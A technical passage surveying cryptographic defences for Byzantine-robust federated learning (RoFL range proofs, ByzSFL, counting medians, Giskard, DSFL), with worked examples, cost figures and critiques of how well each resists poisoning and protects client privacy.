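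Suppose the number is 5 and the client wants to prove that it lies between 0 and 7. In binary, 5 is 101, so the client also commits to the bits 1, 0 and 1. The server combines these commitments with the weights 4, 2 and 1 and checks that the result equals the commitment to 5. The client then only has to prove that each bit is 0 or 1, since three bits cannot make a number above 7.

A commitment to 0 is a power of *h*, so the client can prove that a bit is 0 by showing that it knows the exponent *r*. For example, if *h* = 8 and *r* = 4, the commitment modulo 23 is 8⁴ ≡ 2.

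1. The client picks a random number, 5, and sends 8⁵, which is 16.
2. The server replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The client returns 5 + 3 × 4 = 17, which counts as 6 because the powers of 8 repeat after 11 steps.
4. The server checks that 8⁶ equals 16 × 2³. Both are 13.

A client that does not know the exponent can pass only by guessing the challenge, and the random 5 hides the 4. To prove that a bit is 1, the client divides the commitment by *g* and gives the same proof for the result. A standard extension lets it prove that the bit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. In practice, the client computes the challenge with a hash function, so it can send the whole proof in one message.

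### RoFL: a limit on the size of each update

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added range proofs to the masking method. For each parameter, a client sends *g*ʷ · *h*ʳ and *g*ʳ, the two parts of an exponential ElGamal ciphertext in reverse order. No party has a decryption key. The random numbers *r* act as masks, and the remaining clients help the server find the total of these masks. The server multiplies all the commitments, removes the total mask and finds the sum by search.

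The server can limit either the size of each entry or the length of the whole update. To limit the length, clients also commit to the square of each entry and prove that the squares add up to less than the square of the limit. They still have to prove that each entry is small, because a large square could wrap around to a small number. Modulo 1,000, for example, the square of 100 is 10,000, which counts as 0.

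A good limit is close to the length of an honest update, which shrinks as training proceeds. Lycklama and colleagues therefore have clients report the lengths of their updates, and they set the limit to 1.5 times the median. The median tolerates false reports from a minority of clients, but the server learns the lengths.

Bulletproofs merges the range proofs for all parameters into one. For 8,192 parameters with 8 bits each, the merged proof has 36 group elements, or about 1.2 KB. The other parts of the message are much larger. With 262,000 parameters, each client uploaded 51 MB to prove a limit on entries and 75 MB to prove a limit on length, compared with about 1 MB unencrypted. Creating the proofs took a client about two and a half minutes on a fast machine and eight on a slow one. Checking them took the server about 20 seconds per client.

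The table shows the time per training round with 48 clients. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the full-proof times for the two larger models.

| Model | Parameters | Masking only | With limits on all entries | With spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| ResNet-20 (images) | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s | 131 s |
| LSTM (text) | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s | 1,114 s |

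With spot checks, the server asks for proofs on a random selection of parameters after the clients have committed to all of them. If an attacker breaks the limit on 0.5% of the parameters, about 3,700 checks have only a one in a hundred million chance of missing it, however large the model is. But an attacker who breaks the limit on a single parameter out of 262,000 would escape the same number of checks almost 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues argue that such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. That may be true of a backdoor, but an attacker can ruin a classifier more easily, by giving one class such a large bias in the last layer that the model always chooses it.

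Range proofs for 8,192 parameters took a client 5.5 seconds with RoFL's commitments and at least 208 seconds with lattice encryption. Hospitals that choose lattice schemes for long-term secrecy would therefore face much slower proofs. RoFL uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, so anyone who stores the commitments and later learns to compute discrete logarithms on that curve can read every update.

### Harmful updates within the limit

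A range proof shows only that an update is small, so a small malicious update still passes. A limit works well against attacks that need a large update. In one test, Lycklama and colleagues tried to make a digit classifier read every 7 as a 1. Without a limit, one client among 30 succeeded in a single round by multiplying its update by 30. Limiting the update's length stopped this attack, even when the client repeated it every round. But an attacker who controlled more than a quarter of the clients succeeded more than half the time despite the limit.

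Rare inputs are easier to attack, because few honest clients have examples that would correct the model. A single client that targeted only European-style 7s and took part in every round reached 50% success after 75 rounds. Making an image classifier classify one airline's planes as trucks took about 500 rounds. Attackers can also make common images rare by adding a fixed pattern of pixels to them. A client can plant a rare backdoor without tampering with its update, by training normally on mislabelled images, and all its proofs will be valid.

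Lycklama and colleagues consider these attacks a minor concern in practice, because a server that picks clients at random from hundreds of thousands of phones rarely picks the same attacker many times. This argument does not apply to a group of ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

### ByzSFL: proving a weight

A client can also prove that its update is close to a public reference. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the server trains a reference model on clean data, and each client proves that its model is close enough to the reference in both distance and direction.

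Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, replace this pass-or-fail test with weights. They use the cosine-similarity weights from FLTrust, with zero for negative similarities. Each client scales its update to the length of the reference, multiplies it by its weight, and encrypts the result and the weight with Paillier. It also attaches a proof that it followed these steps. Suppose the reference is (3, 4):

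| Client | Update | Weight | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | (3.84, 2.88) |
| B | (300, 400) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| C | (−30, −40) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | 1.96 | (6.84, 6.88) |

The server checks the proofs and adds the ciphertexts. A separate key holder decrypts the two sums and divides one by the other to get (3.49, 3.51). If only one client has a positive weight, the key holder sees a rescaled version of that client's update.

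Clients receive the reference, so an attacker can build a harmful update from it that remains similar to it, although Fan and colleagues expect harmful updates to have very low similarity. For example, if the reference is (3, 4), adding the perpendicular vector (−2, 1.5) gives (1, 5.5), which still has a weight of 0.89. The evaluation measures time and traffic but doesn't test any attacks.

With 304,000 parameters, a ByzSFL client needed 76 seconds to encrypt and 8.4 seconds to create its proof, and uploaded 128 MB. The proof is only 803 bytes because ByzSFL uses Groth16, which produces very short proofs. Fan and colleagues report 38 seconds per round with 19,000 parameters, compared with 3,224 seconds for their own version with CKKS and 122 to 131 seconds for RoFL. The RoFL times match those in the RoFL paper exactly, so they were probably taken from it and measured on different machines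 with a different number of clients.

The proving times are also suspiciously short. To prove that a ciphertext is correct, a client has to express every step of the encryption in a form that takes far longer to process than the encryption itself. Yet proving took only a ninth as long as encryption. Lycklama and colleagues needed 610 seconds to create a Groth16 proof for only 8,192 ElGamal commitments. One of the protocol descriptions in *ByzSFL* may explain the difference. Its proof takes only the reference update as public input, not the client's ciphertexts, so a client could create a valid proof for a harmless update and send the encryption of a harmful one.

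Groth16 also needs a trusted setup, which the key holder runs. A dishonest key holder could keep the setup's random numbers and use them to forge proofs.

Fan and colleagues say their software also supports Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. But these rules depend on every client's update, and a client can only prove statements about its own update and public values.

### A median from yes-or-no answers

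Clients can find a median together without seeing each other's values by comparing their own with a public number, the pivot. Each client answers 1 if its value is at or below the pivot and 0 otherwise. If at least three of five clients answer 1, the median is at or below the pivot; otherwise, it is above. Each round halves the interval that contains the median.

Take the earlier values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, where 100 comes from an attacker, and start with the interval from −3 to 3:

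| Round | Interval | Pivot | Sum of answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 to 3 | 0 | 0 | Above |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 1.5 | 4 | At or below |
| 3 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Above |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 1.125 | 4 | At or below |
| 5 | 0.75 to 1.125 | 0.9375 | 1 | Above |

The median lies between 0.9375 and 1.125, so the result is the midpoint, 1.03. The true median is 1.0. If the attacker answered 1 in every round instead of 0, each sum would rise by one and the result would be the same. Even if the attacker gives contradictory answers in different rounds, it can't change any sum by more than one.

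The clients need log₂(2*u*/*q*) rounds, rounded up, to narrow the interval [−*u*, *u*] to a width of *q*. Here, 2*u*/*q* = 6/0.2 = 30, so a width of 0.2 takes five rounds. Reaching the precision of a 16-bit code takes 16 rounds, however many clients take part. The clients process all model parameters in parallel, and each parameter has its own pivot.

This suits additive encryption well. Each client encrypts its answers, the server adds them, and the key holder decrypts and publishes the counts. With ten clients, a count fits in four bits, so a Paillier message with a 2,048-bit *n* holds 511 counts. For a million parameters, a client uploads 1.0 MB per round, or 16 MB for all 16 rounds. At the encryption speed measured for BatchCrypt, encryption would take each client about 40 seconds, compared with 52 to 116 hours for the two-party comparisons described earlier. Lower precision would save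 more time. SABLE trained its models with 2 to 4 bits per value, which would take two to four rounds.

These figures don't include the proof that every answer is 0 or 1. Each client has to provide this proof because a Byzantine client could otherwise encrypt a 10 instead of a 1 and outvote the others. With proofs like RoFL's, each answer needs its own commitment and takes up about 192 bytes, or 3.1 GB for 16 million answers. A better method would prove many packed answers at once.

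### What the counts reveal

Whoever sees the counts learns more than the median. In the example, the counts show that one client's value is at or below 0.9375, three are between 0.9375 and 1.125, and one is above 1.5. They do not show which client gave which answer unless all clients gave the same one. For instance, a count of 0 in the third round means that all five values are above 0.75. Four clients who pool their answers can subtract them from each count to get the fifth client's answer.

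A malicious server could also choose pivots other than those the protocol specifies. It could find the smallest value by searching for the point where the count first rises from 0 to 1, and then find all the others in order. Clients can prevent this if they see the decrypted counts, because they can compute the next pivot themselves and refuse to answer for any other.

In signSGD with majority vote, a simpler scheme, each client sends only the sign of each gradient entry, and the majority decides whether the corresponding weight goes up or down. Joo, Hong and Shin (2026), in *TIERSECAGG*, point out that adding up the votes reveals the exact tally, although the server needs only the majority sign.

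Their system hides the tally by computing the majority as a polynomial on secret shares. The devices receive shares of a random number *r* and of its powers in advance. Suppose the sum of the votes is *x* = 3 and *r* = 10. The devices reveal only *x* − *r* = −7. Since *x* = −7 + *r*, its square is 49 − 14*r* + *r*², which equals 49 − 140 + 100 = 9. The devices can compute shares of this square from their shares of *r* and *r*² by addition and multiplication by public numbers. Higher powers work the same way. Each vote needs a fresh *r*, and a majority among ten devices takes a polynomial of degree up to 10, so the preparation takes considerable work.

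### Giskard: counting without a server

Giskard (Touat et al., June 2026) finds the median by counting, without a server. Instead of homomorphic encryption, it uses Shamir's secret sharing, which lets parties add two secrets by adding their shares.

A random draw assigns the parties to small committees arranged in a tree. In each round, every party splits its answers into shares for the members of a committee at the bottom of the tree. The committee multiplies each answer *b* by 1 − *b* and reveals the product, which is zero only if *b* is 0 or 1. It replaces invalid answers with 0, adds up the rest and passes fresh shares of the sum to the next committee up. The committee at the top adds random noise to the total, reveals the noisy count and sends the next pivots down the tree.

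The design tolerates malicious parties if they make up less than a quarter of the total. Touat and colleagues prove that, without noise, the result stays close to the mean of the honest values. For five clients with one attacker, it is at most 1.41 standard deviations of those values plus half the width of the last interval away from that mean.

The noise provides differential privacy for each party's whole data set, but it has to be large enough to protect every count for every parameter. By their formula, one aggregation of a million parameters with ten rounds of counting needs noise with a standard deviation of about 2,200 in each count to achieve an ε of about 8. That much noise could be acceptable in a count over a million phones, but it would make a count over ten hospitals useless.

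The results for up to a million parties are estimates from a cost model based on a working implementation, and they cover a single scalar median. With 10% of the parties Byzantine, the busiest party would send and receive 392 GB in a network of a thousand and 1.99 TB in a network of a million, mostly to generate the noise jointly. With 20% Byzantine, the committees have to be larger, and the busiest of a million parties would handle 3.09 petabytes. Designs that give all the work to one committee needed up to 722 times as much traffic per party. But a model has many thousands of parameters, so the traffic would have to fall enormously before anyone could train one this way.

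Touat and colleagues tested accuracy separately, without cryptography. With 100 parties, 25 of them Byzantine, the counting median reached 97% accuracy on handwritten digits under a strong attack when all parties had similar data. When most of each party's data came from one or a few digits, its accuracy fell to 18%, while the trimmed mean reached 47%. In a test with 11,850 parties, adding noise to the counts gave better accuracy than adding it to each update in 11 of 12 cases. But some of the best results had an ε of 100, which guarantees practically no privacy.

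Krum depends on the distances between pairs of clients' updates, so it can't be reduced to a few counts. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) has the clients compute these distances on secret shares. Every client sends a share of its update to every other client. To compare two updates, each client subtracts its share of one from its share of the other, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives a share of the squared distance.

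The server reconstructs the distances in plaintext. It then applies Krum to sums of neighbouring updates, so the result no longer exposes a single client's update. But doubling the number of clients quadruples the traffic for each of them, and the privacy proof assumes that no client colludes with the server.

### Sums over small groups

The server can avoid nonlinear steps on encrypted data by dividing the clients into groups. It adds the ciphertexts within each group, the key holder decrypts the group sums, and the server applies a robust aggregation rule to the decrypted sums. Clients do no more work than in ordinary encrypted averaging.

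One attacker can spoil the sum of its whole group, so smaller groups leave more sums intact. But a smaller group also hides its members less. If *f* attackers join *f* different groups, the median of the group averages is safe only if there are at least 2*f* + 1 groups. If *c* clients collude with the server, each group needs at least *c* + 2 members, so that the sum still mixes two honest updates. Together, this requires

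*K* ≥ (2*f* + 1)(*c* + 2)

clients. Ten hospitals can form three groups, which protects them against one attacker and one colluder. Protection against two of each would take 20 hospitals. With 100 clients and ten attackers, some groups can have no more than four members, which is enough to withstand two colluders.

Groups should also not overlap, because the server could then subtract one group's total from another's. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) uses overlapping groups, with two servers and no encryption. It is meant to repair LSFL, in which each client sends its update plus a random number to one server and its update minus that number to another. For each client, the second server sends the first half of the share it received minus the average of all updates.

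Suppose a client's update is 9, its random number is 3 and the average is 6.5. The servers receive 12 and 6, and the second server sends 3 − 6.5 = −3.5. In the attack that Herath and colleagues describe, one colluding client reveals its own share, and the first server can work out all the others. But the first server needs to learn only the average, which every client receives. Adding 6.5 to −3.5 gives 3, so the missing share is 6, and the mean of 12 and 6 is the client's update, 9.

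DSFL reveals only group sums, but its example with ten clients still has the flaw that DSFL was supposed to fix, because a single client colluding with the second server can expose another client's update. One group consists of clients 1, 6 and 8, and another of clients 1, 6 and 9. Subtracting one sum from the other gives the difference between the updates of clients 8 and 9, so if client 8 tells the second server its update, the server can compute client 9's.

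The filter also has a problem. The second server measures the squared distance between each group's average and the overall average. A client's score is the sum of these distances over all its groups, and DSFL keeps the eight clients whose scores are closest to the median. Suppose nine honest clients send 1 and client 4, an attacker, sends −8. The overall average is then 0.1.

| Group members | Group average | Squared distance |
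|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 8 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1, 2, 4 | −2 | 4.41 |
| 5, 8, 10 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3, 7, 10 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1, 6, 9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.81 |

The attacker belongs to only one of these groups and gets a score of 4.41. Clients 1 and 2 share that group with the attacker but also belong to others, so they score 6.03 and 5.22. The median score is 1.62, so DSFL removes the honest clients 1 and 2 and keeps the attacker. The average falls from 0.1 to −0.125, further from the honest value than without a filter. The first server draws the groups at random, so the attacker will not always survive the filter. Scoring clients by their average distance per group instead of the sum would remove the penalty for belonging to more groups.

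In experiments with 10% to 30% of clients flipping labels, DSFL kept 93% to 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison with federated averaging is hard to interpret because, on CIFAR-100, DSFL with 30% attackers reached 68%, while federated averaging without attackers reached only 55%. A filter cannot explain that gap, so the training conditions probably differed. The reported time and communication per round are low, at 56 milliseconds and about 1.1 MB. But the same comparison lists an unencrypted update at 512 KB, enough for only 128,000 parameters, while the ResNet-18 model used for CIFAR has about 11 million.

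### The load on each client

The table scales the measurements to one aggregation of a million parameters with ten clients. The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. The estimate for counting with proofs assumes that proving time grows with the total number of bits.

| Design | Upload per client | Encryption and proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Group sums, packed Paillier | 5 MB | 13 s |
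| Counting median, packed Paillier, no proofs | 16 MB | 40 s |
| RoFL, limit on entries | 195 MB | 10 min |
| ByzSFL | 420 MB | 5 min |
| Counting median with proofs like RoFL's | 3.1 GB | 22 min |

On the 40-megabit connection from the earlier example, 195 MB takes 39 seconds to upload and 3.1 GB takes more than ten minutes. The counting median also requires all clients to stay online for 16 message exchanges, which is easier for ten hospitals than for phones.
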